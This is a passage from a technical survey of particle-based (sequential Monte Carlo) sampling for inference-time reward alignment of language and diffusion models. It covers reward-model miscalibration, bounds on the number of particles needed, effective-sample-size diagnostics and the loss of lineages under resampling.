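Potaptchik and colleagues use these endings to estimate the gradient of log V, which determines how the sampler shifts each denoising step. In the exact theory, this shift alone makes the base model sample from the tilted distribution, much as the one-particle sampler does with exact values. Their steered sampler used one particle and beat best-of-1000 on several rewards for ImageNet pictures, with a fraction of the compute. But a single particle is not reweighted against others, so no final weight cancels an error in the estimated gradient. The estimate becomes exact only as the number of sampled endings grows,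 and only if the map has learned the right distribution. Scoring higher than best-of-1000 on reward does not show how closely the output distribution matches the target.

### Process reward models that are confident too early

The first lines of a mathematical solution give little indication of whether the answer will be right, so early scores should be nearly equal. In *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) cut off solutions to 128 problems after 1,000 tokens and compared the process reward model's scores with the share of continuations that ended correctly. The scores were consistently too high.

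Wrong scores do damage when they create large differences between particles early in the run. Resampling then keeps mostly copies of a few partial solutions and drops others that might have succeeded, which Giannone and colleagues call premature exploitation. Scores that are too high by the same factor for every particle do no harm, because the factor cancels when the weights are normalised. On competition problems, standard particle filtering produced mostly short answers.

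They describe the score both as an approximate probability of correctness and as an unnormalised log-likelihood. Only a log-likelihood fits such a collapse. If the sampler exponentiated a probability between 0 and 1, the weights would differ by at most a factor of 2.7, and the ESS would be at least 79% of N.

The target distribution also multiplies the scores from all steps, so the errors do not cancel at the end. More particles would reduce the random error from resampling, but the sampler would still converge to a distribution distorted by the early scoring errors.

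Their remedy, entropic particle filtering, divides the scores by a temperature before exponentiating them:

temperature = (N / ESS) × (1 − t/T)

Here t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. The rule applies only in the first half of a run and when the ESS is at most half of N, so the temperature is never below 1. With eight particles and an ESS of 2, the temperature is 4 at the start and 2 at the halfway point. This makes uneven weights flatter, so more partial solutions survive.

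An optional look-ahead runs a one-step rollout for each particle, scores the new step with the same process reward model, multiplies the particle's weight by that score and discards the step. This factor also changes the target distribution unless a later weight divides it out.

The table shows accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, averaged over budgets of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 particles and over five runs. The generators are two small Qwen3 models with their long reasoning mode switched off.

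| Model and exam | Best-of-N | Particle filtering | Entropic | Entropic with look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, AIME 2024 | 6.0% | 12.2% | 11.4% | 13.5% |
| 0.6B, AIME 2025 | 15.8% | 16.4% | 18.4% | 19.6% |
| 1.7B, AIME 2024 | 18.8% | 20.4% | 25.0% | 25.6% |
| 1.7B, AIME 2025 | 18.4% | 18.6% | 20.8% | 23.0% |

The entropic version compared better with standard particle filtering when solutions could be longer. With the 1.7B model on AIME 2025, it scored 18.9% against 20.0% for standard particle filtering at a limit of 4,000 tokens, and 38.9% against 26.6% at 12,000 tokens. This fits the diagnosis, because committing early can do more harm in a long solution.

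Giannone and colleagues say that the entropic version has the greatest advantage with few particles, but their results are mixed. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on AIME 2024, it lowered an average weighted towards small budgets from 7.0% to 5.6% and raised one weighted towards large budgets from 11.2% to 17.1%. The gains on easier problems were small. The largest, from 60.2% to 66.4% on MATH500, amounts to eight problems out of 128.

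All these figures are for the single answer that the process reward model selects from each run, so they measure problem-solving, not how closely the samples match the target distribution. Flatter weights keep a doubtful partial solution among the particles until better evidence is available, but, as Giannone and colleagues acknowledge, they cannot correct for a reward model that is consistently wrong.

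## How many particles would be enough?

Statisticians studied how many draws are needed for accurate sampling long before anyone steered a language model. They began with the simplest case, in which N independent draws from the base model are weighted once at the end.

### One weighting step and exp(KL)

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that under a certain condition the necessary and sufficient number of draws is about exp(L), where L is the KL divergence of the target from the base model. Let ρ(x) = p_β(x)/p(x) be the density ratio, so that L is the average of log ρ under the target. With N = exp(L + t) draws, the average relative error in the estimate of Z is at most

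exp(−t/4) + 2 √P(log ρ > L + t/2)

where P is a probability under the target. With only N = exp(L − t) draws, the chance that the estimate reaches even half of Z is at most

exp(−t/2) + 2 P(log ρ ≤ L − t/2)

They prove a similar pair of bounds for averages that use normalised weights. If log ρ is concentrated, meaning close to L for nearly all of the target's outputs, both probabilities are small for moderate t, and exp(L) separates failure from success on a logarithmic scale.

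The theorem applies directly to reward tilts. L is β times the target's average reward, minus log Z, and the standard deviation of log ρ is β times the reward's standard deviation under the target. For an output with many independent parts, L grows in proportion to the length, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the length, so long outputs tend to satisfy the condition. For example, if an output has 100 independent symbols, each good with probability 0.5 under the base model and 0.7 under the target, then L is 8.2 and exp(L) is about 3,700.

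The condition fails in the two-outcome example, where a reward of 1 has probability 0.01 under the base model and 0.60 under the target. L is 2.09, so exp(L) is about 8. But log ρ is 4.09 for the rare outcome and −0.91 for the common one, and neither is near 2.09. Eight draws from the base model include the rare outcome less than 8% of the time. The theorem still holds, but its upper bound on the error stays above 1 until N reaches about 440.

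The ceiling q(x) ≤ N p(x) leads to a more direct test. No rule that picks one of N base-model draws can bring the TV distance below the target's average of

max(0, 1 − N/ρ(x))

The number of particles must therefore exceed the density ratio of most target outputs. For the two-outcome example with eight draws, the minimum distance is 0.52 and the actual distance is 0.53. For the 100 symbols, the minimum is 0.78 with 64 draws and still 0.40 with 3,700. So one-step weighting begins to work at around exp(L) particles, but an accurate sample takes considerably more.

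Another criterion is the chi-square divergence of the target from the base model, which equals the CV² of the soft best-of-n bound. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) reviews bounds on the worst-case bias and mean squared error for bounded functions. These bounds guarantee accuracy once N is well above 1 + CV², which is 36 in the two-outcome example and 2.8 million for the 100 symbols. The KL divergence gives only 3,700 for the 100 symbols. The chi-square figure is so much larger because rare, enormous weights dominate a squared error. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) links each divergence to a class of functions whose averages are to be estimated, and notes that the average absolute error can be moderate even where the mean squared error is infinite.

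Chatterjee and Diaconis show that estimating the probability of one particular event to within a small relative error requires a different L, the divergence of the target restricted to that event. In the two-outcome example, restricting the target to reward 1 leaves a single outcome with a density ratio of 100. The log ratio is then constant, and the theorem gives 100 draws, the inverse of the outcome's base probability. For such problems, *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) gives a single necessary and sufficient condition, which closes the gap between the upper and lower bounds.

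### When one particle takes all the weight

Weather forecasters met another form of this problem when they tried to use particle filters to combine forecasts with new observations. After one or two updates, a single particle often had nearly all the weight. Bengtsson, Bickel and Li (2008) explained why in *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited*.

In a large system, the logarithm of a weight is a sum of many small contributions, so it is roughly normally distributed, with some standard deviation τ. Among N particles, the largest log-weight exceeds the second largest by about τ/√(2 log N). With 32 particles and τ = 10, this gap is about 3.8, which makes the top particle exp(3.8), or about 45, times as heavy as the next. Adding particles narrows the gap slowly, because going from 32 to 1,024 raises √(2 log N) only from 2.6 to 3.7.

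Bengtsson and colleagues proved that the largest weight tends to 1 if log N is small compared with the cube root of the system's dimension. For Gaussian systems, they argued that log N need only be small compared with the dimension itself. In their simulations, N grew as the dimension to the power 2.5, up to 100,000 particles for 100 dimensions in the Gaussian case, and the largest weight still moved towards 1. Heavy-tailed observation noise slowed this collapse but did not prevent it.

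The dimension affects the required number of particles only through the spread of the weights. *Obstacles to high-dimensional particle filtering* (2008) shows that this number grows exponentially with the variance of the log-likelihood, which corresponds to the log-weight here. One 200-dimensional example needed at least 10^11 particles. *Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions* (Bickel, Li and Bengtsson, 2008) makes the Gaussian argument rigorous and replaces the dimension with an effective dimension, the sum of the variances that are detectable from the observations. If this sum stays bounded, the weights do not collapse, however many dimensions the system has.

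For a reward tilt, the log-weight is β r(x), so its standard deviation τ is β times the standard deviation of the reward under the base model. Doubling β quadruples the variance of the log-weight. Images with a million pixels cause no difficulty if their rewards vary little. If the reward is normally distributed under the base model, the KL divergence is τ²/2, and the minimum TV distance follows from the formula above.

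| τ | exp(KL) | Smallest possible TV, 4 draws | Smallest possible TV, 64 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 90 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 3,000 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 270,000 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

At β = 10, a reward with a standard deviation of 0.3 is already in the third row, where four draws leave a distance of at least 0.75 under any selection rule.

### What resampling saves

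These limits apply to a single selection. SMC spreads the reweighting over T steps, so each resampling only has to correct for the change since the last one. Golowich and colleagues bound the resulting error in terms of two quantities.

The action-level coverage constant, C, is the largest factor by which the value function can rise in one step. Equivalently, the target never makes any single step more than C times as probable as the base model does. The other quantity is the chi-square divergence at step t between the partial outputs that the exact values favour and those that the estimates favour:

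χ²_t = E[V̂/V] × E[V/V̂] − 1

Both averages run over partial outputs of the target. Multiplying every estimate at a step by the same factor leaves χ²_t unchanged. With N particles, the TV distance between the output law and the target is then at most

√(C/N) × (T + √χ²_1 + … + √χ²_{T−1})

Perfect scores make every χ²_t zero and leave T √(C/N). For 20 steps, C = 2 and a TV distance of 0.1, this gives

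N = 20² × 2 / 0.1² = 80,000

Now suppose the estimates are right for half of the target's partial outputs and twice the correct value for the other half. Then χ²_t = 1.5 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.125 at every step before the last, and N rises to 143,000.

A coverage constant C of 2 is modest. If the base model gives a token probability 0.01 and the target gives it 0.5, C is at least 50, and the bound is 2 million particles even with perfect scores. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the value function lies between 1 and exp(β), so C is at most exp(β). At β = 5, C can be as high as 148, which gives a bound of 5.9 million particles.

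An upper bound shows that this many particles are enough for every problem that meets the conditions, but not that any problem needs that many. The proof tracks a running estimate of Z, corrected for the errors in the scores, and adds up the average size of its change at each step, without allowing for changes that cancel. Independent errors would partly cancel, so their total would grow with √T instead of T. Proofs that use this cancellation usually bound the variance of the running estimate. Golowich and colleagues construct a case in which every χ²_t is at most 2 but this variance grows exponentially with T, so such a proof would need stronger assumptions about the scores.

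They also prove a version for scores that are occasionally very wrong, which can make χ² enormous. Pick any threshold M. Partial outputs that the scores underrate by a factor of M or more, after normalisation, add only their probability under the target to the bound, and M replaces the chi-square terms for the rest:

T √(M C/N) + (the sum of those probabilities over the steps before the last)

Suppose the scores are too low by a factor of at least ten for 0.1% of the target's partial outputs at each of 19 steps. The second term is then 0.019, and adding particles does not reduce it for a fixed M. With C = 2, keeping the total at 0.1 takes 1.2 million particles.

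### Perfect scores still leave an error

Golowich and colleagues use a sequence of coin flips to show that the number of particles standard SMC needs must grow with sequence length. In their example, the scores are exact, and the base model writes T symbols, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Every 1 doubles the exponentiated reward, so under the target each symbol is independently 1 with probability 2/3.

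The output law of SMC also consists of independent symbols, but each is 1 with probability

p_N = E[2A / (N + A)]

where A is the number of particles that have just written a 1, out of N. With one particle this is 0.5, the base model's probability. With four it is 0.627, and with six 0.641. The shortfall comes from normalising the weights, because a particle that writes a 1 gains less when others have done the same. For large N the shortfall is about 0.15/N per symbol. Over T symbols it shifts the number of 1s by an amount proportional to T/N, against a natural spread proportional to √T. The TV distance is therefore of order √T/N, and N must grow at least as fast as √T.

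For 20 symbols, the distance is about 0.15 with four particles and just under 0.10 with six. The coverage constant of this problem is 4/3, for which the upper bound gives 53,000 particles. With intermediate resampling, a sequence 100 times as long needs about ten times as many particles, or roughly 60. Weighting complete sequences once would need about exp(113), or 10^49, which is infeasible. However, this problem is unusually favorable because every score is exact and no early choice affects what can come later.

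Golowich and colleagues list the gap between their bounds as an open problem. With perfect scores, the upper bound on N grows as T² and the lower bound as √T. The error also falls as 1/√N in the upper bound and as 1/N in the lower bound.

Another lower bound covers any "myopic" particle method, meaning one that chooses its particles at each step without using scores from later steps. If the scores may be wrong by a constant factor, here up to e³ or about 20, then for long enough outputs no such method can guarantee a TV distance of 1/3 with

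log T / (4 log log T)

particles or fewer, even when C = 2. Its practical force is small. For a million steps the expression equals 1.3, so it rules out only a single particle, and the proof covers only sufficiently large T. The result matters in principle, because it shows that no resampling rule can make the required number of particles independent of length without looking ahead.

### SMC with rejection sampling

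The loss in the coin example disappears if particles stop competing for weight. Golowich and colleagues' SMC with rejection sampling builds each new population one particle at a time. It picks a random member of the old population, lets the base model extend it by one step, and keeps the result with probability

V̂(new) / (η V̂(old))

It repeats this until it has N particles. The constant η must be at least the largest rise in V̂ over one step, so that the probability never exceeds 1. Whether the sampler keeps an extension no longer depends on the other particles. With exact values and N = 1, this procedure implements the exact one-particle sampler.

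The TV distance is now at most

(√χ²_1 + … + √χ²_T) / √N

The bound is zero when the scores are perfect, whatever the length. In the example where half of the scores are double what they should be, about 4,500 particles are enough, instead of 143,000. The coverage constant now affects the running time instead of the number of particles, because each accepted step takes about η attempts. In this example η may have to be 4, so the guaranteed reduction in computation is about eightfold instead of thirtyfold.

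A separate modification applies rejection to whole runs of ordinary SMC. To give each run its proper weight, the sampler accepts the run's output with probability proportional to its estimate of Z, and otherwise starts again. If V̂ is always within a factor K of V, N needs to grow only in proportion to

T K⁴ C² log(KT/δ)

to reach a TV distance of δ, with a number of restarts of order K² log(1/δ). Halving the error then costs a small addition instead of four times as many particles. But the user has to know K to set the acceptance probability, and K is a worst case over every possible partial output.

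### Local errors that compound

*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* measures the quality of the scores differently. The Bellman error ε compares each estimate with the base model's average of the estimates one step later, which would equal it if the values were exact. The two must agree within a factor of 1 + ε for every partial output. The paper also assumes that V̂ never rises or falls by more than a factor B in one step. Standard SMC then reaches a TV distance of δ with

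N = B⁶ T (1 + ε)^(6(T−1)) / (2δ)

For perfect scores, B = 2, T = 20 steps and δ = 0.1, this bound gives 6,400 particles, compared with 80,000 from Golowich and colleagues' bound. It grows linearly in T and 1/δ rather than quadratically, but it also grows with the sixth power of B. With the other values unchanged, it is smaller than theirs only when B is below about 3.3.

Imperfect scores reverse the comparison much more sharply. In the example where half of the scores are double their correct values, a doubled score can come before correct ones, so 1 + ε can be 2 and B can be 4.

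| Scores (20 steps, C = 2, TV 0.1) | SMC, Golowich and colleagues | SMC, *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* | SMC with rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 80,000 | 6,400 | 1 |
| Half twice too high | 143,000 | about 10^40 | 4,500 |

The numbers differ because a Bellman error describes a single step. If each step can add an error of 5%, the estimate can differ from the true value by a factor of 1.05^T, and the bound has to allow for that. In the example, the scores are always within a factor of two of the true values, however long the output, and Golowich and colleagues' condition uses this limit.

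The same paper proves that accumulated local errors can slow down any algorithm that can only draw continuations from the base model and query the scores. In the worst case, such an algorithm needs time of order (1 + ε)^(2T/3) to get within a TV distance of 1/3 of the target. For 1,000 steps and a Bellman error of 5%, that is about 10^14, up to a constant factor. This expression stays bounded if the error is of order 1/T, so longer outputs need scores with smaller errors at each step, unless the errors cancel instead of compounding.

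### Guarantees for diffusion models

*Theoretical Guarantees for SMC-Guided Diffusion Sampling* (Strasman, Cardoso and colleagues, 2026) splits the error into a part that falls as 1/√N, where N is the number of particles, and a bias that adding particles does not remove. The bias has four sources: the sampler starts from pure Gaussian noise instead of the slightly different distribution that noising real data would produce, the denoising network is imperfect, continuous time is replaced with finite steps, and the potentials may be approximations.

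Three of these sources appear because Strasman and colleagues tilt the distribution of the real data. Inference-time alignment instead tilts the base model as it actually runs, so the starting noise, the network and the step size are part of the base model and cause no sampling error. Approximate potentials also cause no bias if their product over a run equals exp(β r(x)).

They assume that the network pulls distant states back towards the origin, that its output grows at most linearly with distance, and that the time steps are small enough. Together with conditions on the potentials, these assumptions make the sampler's state depend less and less on its earlier states, so later denoising weakens the effect of early errors. Golowich and colleagues do not assume this, which is one reason their bound grows with the number of steps. There is less reason to expect early errors to fade in a language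 model, because a token stays in the text once the model has written it.

Forgetting cannot help if all the particles start in the wrong place. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (Oh, Kim and Lee, 2026) applies the exp(KL) rule to the starting noise. Suppose only a small fraction ε of starting points have predicted clean images in the high-reward region, and the reward gap times β exceeds log(1/ε) by a constant. The KL divergence between the reward-weighted starting distribution and the Gaussian is then at least of order log(1/ε), so by the exp(KL) rule the number of particles has to grow as a power of 1/ε. Oh and colleagues conclude that good scores later in the run cannot make up for a poor start without an impractical number of particles.

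How far this holds depends on the sampler. If each denoising step adds fresh noise, the starting point may have little influence on the final image. Different starting points then have nearly equal exact values, so the ideal starting distribution is close to the Gaussian. The argument is strongest for models that produce an image in a few nearly deterministic steps, because the starting noise largely determines the result and later resampling can only choose among the images that the existing particles would produce.

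## What does the effective sample size reveal, and what does it miss?

The bounds on the number of particles depend on quantities that nobody knows for a real model, such as the errors in the scores. The effective sample size (ESS) requires only the weights from a single run, and some papers cite it as evidence that their particles have not degenerated.

### Where the formula comes from

Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace the idea to a technical report that Kong wrote in 1992. Suppose we want the average of some function h(x) under the target. We could average h over N exact draws from the target, or take a weighted average over N draws from the base model. Kong defined the ESS as

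ESS = N × (variance with exact draws) / (variance with weighted draws)

If 100 weighted draws have an ESS of 10, they are worth ten exact ones.

Neither variance is usually computable, so Kong approximated the ratio. Let W = p_β(x)/p(x), which averages 1 under the base model, and let I be the true average of h. For large N, the variance of the weighted average is about

E[W (h − I)²] / N

with the expectation under the target. If W is uncorrelated with (h − I)², this equals the variance with exact draws multiplied by the target's average of W. That average is 1 + χ², where χ² is the chi-square divergence of the target from the base model. Hence

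ESS ≈ N / (1 + χ²)

Liu and Chen linked this to the usual formula in 1995. If CV is the standard deviation of the weights in a run divided by their mean, then N/(1 + CV²) is exactly one over the sum of the squared normalised weights. The usual ESS therefore estimates χ² from only the particles in the run. In the four-answer example at β = 1, the draws aa, aa, ba and bb have a CV² of 0.75 and an ESS of 2.3. The exact χ² is 1.64, which gives an ESS of 1.5. The draws do not include ab, the answer that contributes most to χ².

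### Five approximations

Elvira and colleagues list five weak steps in the derivation. The two-outcome example shows how much some of them matter. In that example, a reward of 1 has probability 0.01 under the base model and 0.60 under the target.

1. The derivation compares variances and ignores bias. With four particles, the weighted estimate of the probability of reward 1 is zero in 96% of runs. An estimate that is nearly always wrong in the same way has a small variance, so Kong's ratio comes to 6.6, more than the number of particles. Using the mean squared error, which includes bias, gives 0.7.
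2. It assumes independent draws from one proposal. SMC particles are not independent, because resampling gives them common ancestors.
3. It replaces the variance of a ratio of two averages with an expansion that is accurate only for large N.
4. It drops the correlation between W and (h − I)². Keeping this term in the example changes the large-N value of ESS/N for the probability of reward 1 from 1/36 to 1/24.
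5. It assumes that Z = 1 and then puts the unknown Z back at the end.

The value of the resulting formula always lies between 1 and N, whereas Kong's ratio can be close to zero or larger than N. The formula's value is also the same for every function h, although the same weighted draws can be good for estimating the average of one function and useless for another.

Elvira and colleagues tested the formula on a standard normal target, using weighted draws to estimate its mean. When the proposal had the wrong mean, the formula overstated the ESS for 4, 16 and 256 draws, and the gap grew with the mismatch. When the proposal had the wrong width, the formula sometimes understated the ESS. With 16 or 256 draws from a moderately wider proposal, the true ESS was higher than the number of draws. A low computed ESS therefore does not prove that an estimate is bad.

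One of their suggested repairs is to multiply each weight by |h(x)| before normalising. If h is the reward in the two-outcome example, this gives zero divided by zero in 96% of runs with four particles, so the failure is at least visible, unlike with the usual formula.

### A perfect ESS with the reward missing

In the two-outcome example, χ² is 35, so N/(1 + χ²) is about N/36. When N is small, the computed ESS is usually far from N/36. A run without a reward-1 output has N equal weights, so its ESS is exactly N.

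| N | Runs with an ESS of exactly N | ESS with one reward-1 output | N/(1 + χ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 1.04 | 0.11 |
| 16 | 85% | 1.21 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 53% | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| 256 | 8% | 7.30 | 7.08 |

With four particles, the effective sample size (ESS) averages 3.9 over many runs, although the output distribution is 0.56 away from the target. The few runs with a low ESS are the ones that found the rewarded outcome, so discarding them would remove nearly every success. The computed ESS usually agrees with the exact value only when there are hundreds of particles.

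Resampling causes a separate problem because it gives all particles equal weight, which returns the ESS to N even if every particle is a copy of the same one. In a run of four particles with one reward-1 output, the ESS is 1.04 before resampling. In 92% of such runs, resampling fills all four places with that output, and the ESS is then 4.

Resampling makes the weights equal again, so an ESS late in a run covers only the weights since the last resampling. If the weights from different stages were independent, their values of 1 + χ² would multiply. Five stages with an ESS of 2 out of 4 would then correspond to a combined fraction of 1/32 for a sampler that weighted only at the end. This fraction indicates how much selection has taken place, but it doesn't measure SMC's accuracy, because SMC resamples to avoid that loss. The ESS is back to 4 after the fifth resampling and doesn't reflect any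 of this selection. Counting the surviving lineages recovers some of the missing information.

### The Pareto tail index

A few very large weights can make an average unreliable even when N is large. Vehtari and Gelman's *Pareto smoothed importance sampling* (2015) deals with this by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest weights. The fitted tail index k describes how slowly the tail decays. For positive k, the probability of a weight above w shrinks like w^(−1/k), so the weights have a finite variance only if k is below 1/2 and a finite mean only if k is below 1.

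If the probability of a reward above x falls like exp(−x/s), the reward-tilt weight exp(βr) has a Pareto tail with k = βs. Doubling β doubles k, and at β = 10 the weight's variance is infinite if s is at least 0.05.

If the reward has an upper limit, so do the weights, and their variance is finite. A large fitted k then means that the weights seen so far resemble a heavy tail, which is still a useful warning that the largest weights may not have appeared yet. A small k is weaker evidence because the fit uses only the weights seen so far. In the two-outcome example, a run without the rewarded outcome has no tail to fit. Four particles are also too few for a fit, so k is better suited to a pilot run with hundreds of draws from the base model.

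### The estimate of Z across repeated runs

A user can run the sampler many times on the same prompt, record the estimate of Z from each run, and divide the standard deviation of the estimates by their mean. Z depends on the prompt, so runs on different prompts cannot replace these repeats.

This relative standard deviation limits how far the output distribution can be from the target, because Golowich and colleagues' bound on the TV distance is at most half of it. In the two-outcome example with N = 256, the relative standard deviation is 0.37, so the TV distance is at most 0.19. The actual distance is 0.066. With four particles, half the relative standard deviation is 1.5, which is uninformative because TV distance cannot exceed 1.

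The bound depends on the true spread of the estimates of Z, which a handful of runs can badly underestimate. With ten runs of four particles each, there is a 67% chance that no run contains the rewarded outcome. All ten estimates are then 1, so their measured spread is zero. With 100 runs, this chance falls to 2%.

A median estimate of Z that rises with N is another warning sign, because it shows that small runs usually miss part of the weight. The estimate is unbiased, so its mean is the same for every N, but its median is 1 at N = 4 and 2.15 at N = 256, against a true Z of 2.47. If exact samples from the target are available, they can also be used to bound Z from both sides.

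These checks apply to the distribution the weights define, even if it is the wrong one. If a sampler multiplies intermediate scores that never cancel, its estimates may agree perfectly even though the particles approach the wrong distribution.

### Variance estimates from ancestry

Lee and Whiteley (2015), in *Variance estimation in the particle filter*, estimate the error from a single run. Each particle carries the index of its initial ancestor through every resampling. For the average of h over the N final particles, the estimated variance is approximately

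(1/N²) × Σ (n_i d_i)²

Here n_i is the number of final particles descended from initial particle i, and d_i is their mean value of h minus the overall mean. Suppose two of four final particles have some property. If all four have different ancestors, the estimated variance is 0.0625. If the two with the property share one ancestor and the two without it share another, the variance doubles to 0.125, because the run contains only two independent pieces of evidence.

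Lee and Whiteley prove that such estimates, suitably scaled, converge to the correct variance as N grows. The estimates fail in small populations because once all particles descend from one ancestor, the only d_i left is zero, so the estimated variance is also zero. This happened for most prompts in the two-particle image experiment described earlier.

The corresponding estimate for the relative variance of Z is

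1 − (N/(N − 1))^n × (share of particle pairs with different initial ancestors)

after n resamplings. It equals 1 when only one lineage is left, which at least signals a large error. But with four particles and ten resamplings, the factor in front of the share is 17.8. The estimate is then 1 if one lineage survives and −7.9 or lower otherwise. It is correct on average over many runs, in the sense that multiplying it by the squared estimate of Z gives an unbiased estimate of that estimate's variance, but it is useless for a single run of this size.

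With many particles, the output law can be accurate even when the particles within a run lack variety. In one of Lee and Whiteley's examples, the particles move from a broad normal distribution to a target with 30% of its probability near −10 and 70% near 10. The relative variance of the estimated Z is about 2.1/N. With 1,000 particles, its standard deviation is under 5%, so the output law is within a TV distance of about 0.02 of the target. But the variance of the particles' mean is about 822/N, compared with 84/N for independent draws, so the 1,000 particles estimate the mean only about as well as 100 independent samples would.

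*Numerically stable online estimation of variance in particle filters* (2017) traces ancestors back only a fixed number of generations, so the estimate remains usable after all but one of the initial lineages have died out. The method treats particles as unrelated if their most recent common ancestor is further back than that, which is reasonable if the influence of past states fades over time. In generated text, a shared opening remains in every copy, so the estimated variance would tend to be too low.

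### Final ESS values in self-rewarding SMC

Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, steer without an external reward. A particle's weight is the product of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it accepted, so steering favours texts in which the model is confident. With LLaDA-1.5 and four particles, the final ESS was 2.79 on GSM8K and 3.52 on MATH (mathematics problems), and 2.65 on HumanEval and 3.05 on MBPP (programming tasks). Luo and colleagues conclude that no single particle comes to dominate and that the population stays reasonably diverse.

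The figures support the first conclusion only for the final weights. An ESS of 2.65 could mean that one particle has 56% of the weight and the others have 15% each. It could also be an average of many runs near 4 and many near 1.3, since there is only one figure per task.

They do not support the conclusion about diversity. The sampler checks the ESS once per block of 32 tokens and resamples when it falls below 2. If it replaced all four particles with copies of one text shortly before the end, the copies could finish with nearly equal weights and an ESS close to 4. The entropy of the generated text is more relevant evidence. In a separate test with a smaller model, entropy fell from 5.33 with one particle to 5.15 with four and 5.00 with 16. We would expect some decline because the target favours confident text, but we can't tell how much without exact samples from that target.

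The ESS values also do not show that the answers follow the target distribution, because the sampler returns the particle with the highest weight instead of drawing one according to weight. On GSM8K and HumanEval, this choice was more accurate than picking a final particle at random, so it suits a benchmark. But it changes the distribution of the outputs, no matter how even the final weights are.

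### When the weights collapse

Diffusion papers often describe a collapse in the ESS near the end of sampling. Millard, Lindsten and Zhao (2026), in *Particle-Guided Diffusion Models for Partial Differential Equations*, report that the ESS often starts high but falls until one particle carries nearly all the weight. They suggest shrinking noise as the likely cause. A guided proposal shifts the mean of each denoising step a distance d from the base model's mean. If the noise has standard deviation s, the logarithm of the weight that corrects for this shift has standard deviation d/s. The weights therefore become more uneven if s shrinks faster than d.

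In *Multilevel and Sequential Monte Carlo for Training-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Gleich and Schmidler (2026) found an earlier collapse. They steered a model that generates small images towards one of ten classes, using 32 particles and 100 denoising steps. They estimated each particle's value from simulated final images instead of a single average prediction. Without resampling, the ESS began to fall after about 40 steps, and they place the most severe collapse between steps 30 and 80. Early on, every noisy image is about equally likely to end up in the requested class. The weights separate once the final class of each image starts to become clear.

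The timing of a drop in effective sample size can therefore help locate a problem. If the value estimates are accurate, the weights become uneven when the generation process determines something that affects the reward. If the estimates are poor, much of the correction happens only at the final step, when the true reward replaces the last estimate, so a sharp drop there is a reason to suspect the estimates. Gleich and Schmidler give this explanation for the collapse that Wu and colleagues saw in their own sampler, which relies on average predictions.

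Gleich and Schmidler recommend one pilot run to find the steps where resampling is worthwhile. This is sensible when there are only ten classes. If the base model produces them equally often, 32 particles include the requested class in 97% of runs. With a thousand equally likely classes, they include it in only 3% of runs, so a pilot run from the base model could miss the requested class and show a high ESS throughout.

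A collapsed ESS is also a poor guide to the quality of the best output. Millard and colleagues argue that SMC guidance works because it makes several attempts and keeps the good ones, despite severe degeneracy. They compared a guided proposal alone with two four-particle versions on ten equation-solving tasks. The version that would approach the intended target as the number of particles grows had a larger error than the proposal alone on all ten. The other version omits the correction for the guided proposal, so it has a different target. Its error was smaller than that of the proposal alone on seven tasks. Each task has one true solution, so the errors measure accuracy, not how well the samples match a distribution.

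### What a paper should report

A paper that presents particle steering as sampling from a tilted distribution should give:

- the number of particles, the resampling rule and how the sampler picks the returned output;
- the ESS just before each resampling and before the final draw, with its spread across runs;
- the number of initial lineages that survive;
- estimates of Z from repeated runs on the same prompts, for at least two values of N that differ by a factor of ten or more;
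- the share of small runs that contain none of the high-reward outputs found in the larger ones.

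## How much diversity does resampling destroy?

Resampling usually resets the ESS to N, so we need another measure of the variety it destroys. One is the number of surviving lineages.

### One round of resampling

Multinomial resampling loses particles even when the weights give no reason to prefer any of them. Suppose N particles have equal weights. Each draw misses a given particle with probability 1 − 1/N, so all N draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)^N. The expected number of survivors is therefore

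N (1 − (1 − 1/N)^N)

This gives 2.7 survivors out of 4 and 10.3 out of 16, losses of 32% and 36%. For large N the loss approaches 1/e, or 37%. Fewer particles survive on average when the weights are unequal. A lineage with total weight w survives with probability 1 − (1 − w)^N.

A lost lineage never comes back, so the losses accumulate. Jacob, Murray and Rubenthaler (2013), in *Path storage in the particle filter*, trace the particles backwards. With equal weights, any q particles have on average

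N − N(1 − 1/N)^q

different parents in the previous generation. Repeated use of this formula shows that 16 lineages fall to about 7.7 after two rounds and to a little over three after eight. With four particles, all four descend from the same initial particle in 58% of runs after five rounds, the number that Singhal and colleagues used for images. Chance alone causes these losses, because equal weights carry no information about the reward.

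### How fast ancestries merge

Unequal weights speed up the merging. Two independent draws both pick particle i with probability w_i², where w_i is its normalised weight. The sum of w_i² over all particles is the probability that two offspring have the same parent, and it equals 1/ESS, as Koskela, Johansen and colleagues (2018) note in *Asymptotic genealogies of interacting particle systems*.

The ESS just before resampling therefore predicts how much ancestry the next round will destroy. The running total of 1/ESS over the rounds can serve as a clock. Koskela and colleagues prove that, for large N and under strong conditions, ancestries measured on this clock follow Kingman's coalescent, a standard model from population genetics in which each pair of lineages merges at rate 1. On average, all N particles share a common ancestor once the clock reaches 2(1 − 1/N). For 32 particles, this takes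 about 62 rounds if they are equally weighted and about 16 if the ESS is 8 before every round. Individual runs vary widely, with a standard deviation more than half the mean.

The proof assumes bounded weights and a process that can move from any state to any other with comparable probability. Generated text breaks the second assumption, because every continuation contains the text before it. Koskela and colleagues simulated a process outside their assumptions, with 8,192 particles, and still found that the time to a common ancestor grew in proportion to N. Filters with as few as 128 particles gave similar results. With a language model, lineages may merge faster than the theory predicts if copies of a promising opening keep receiving high weights.

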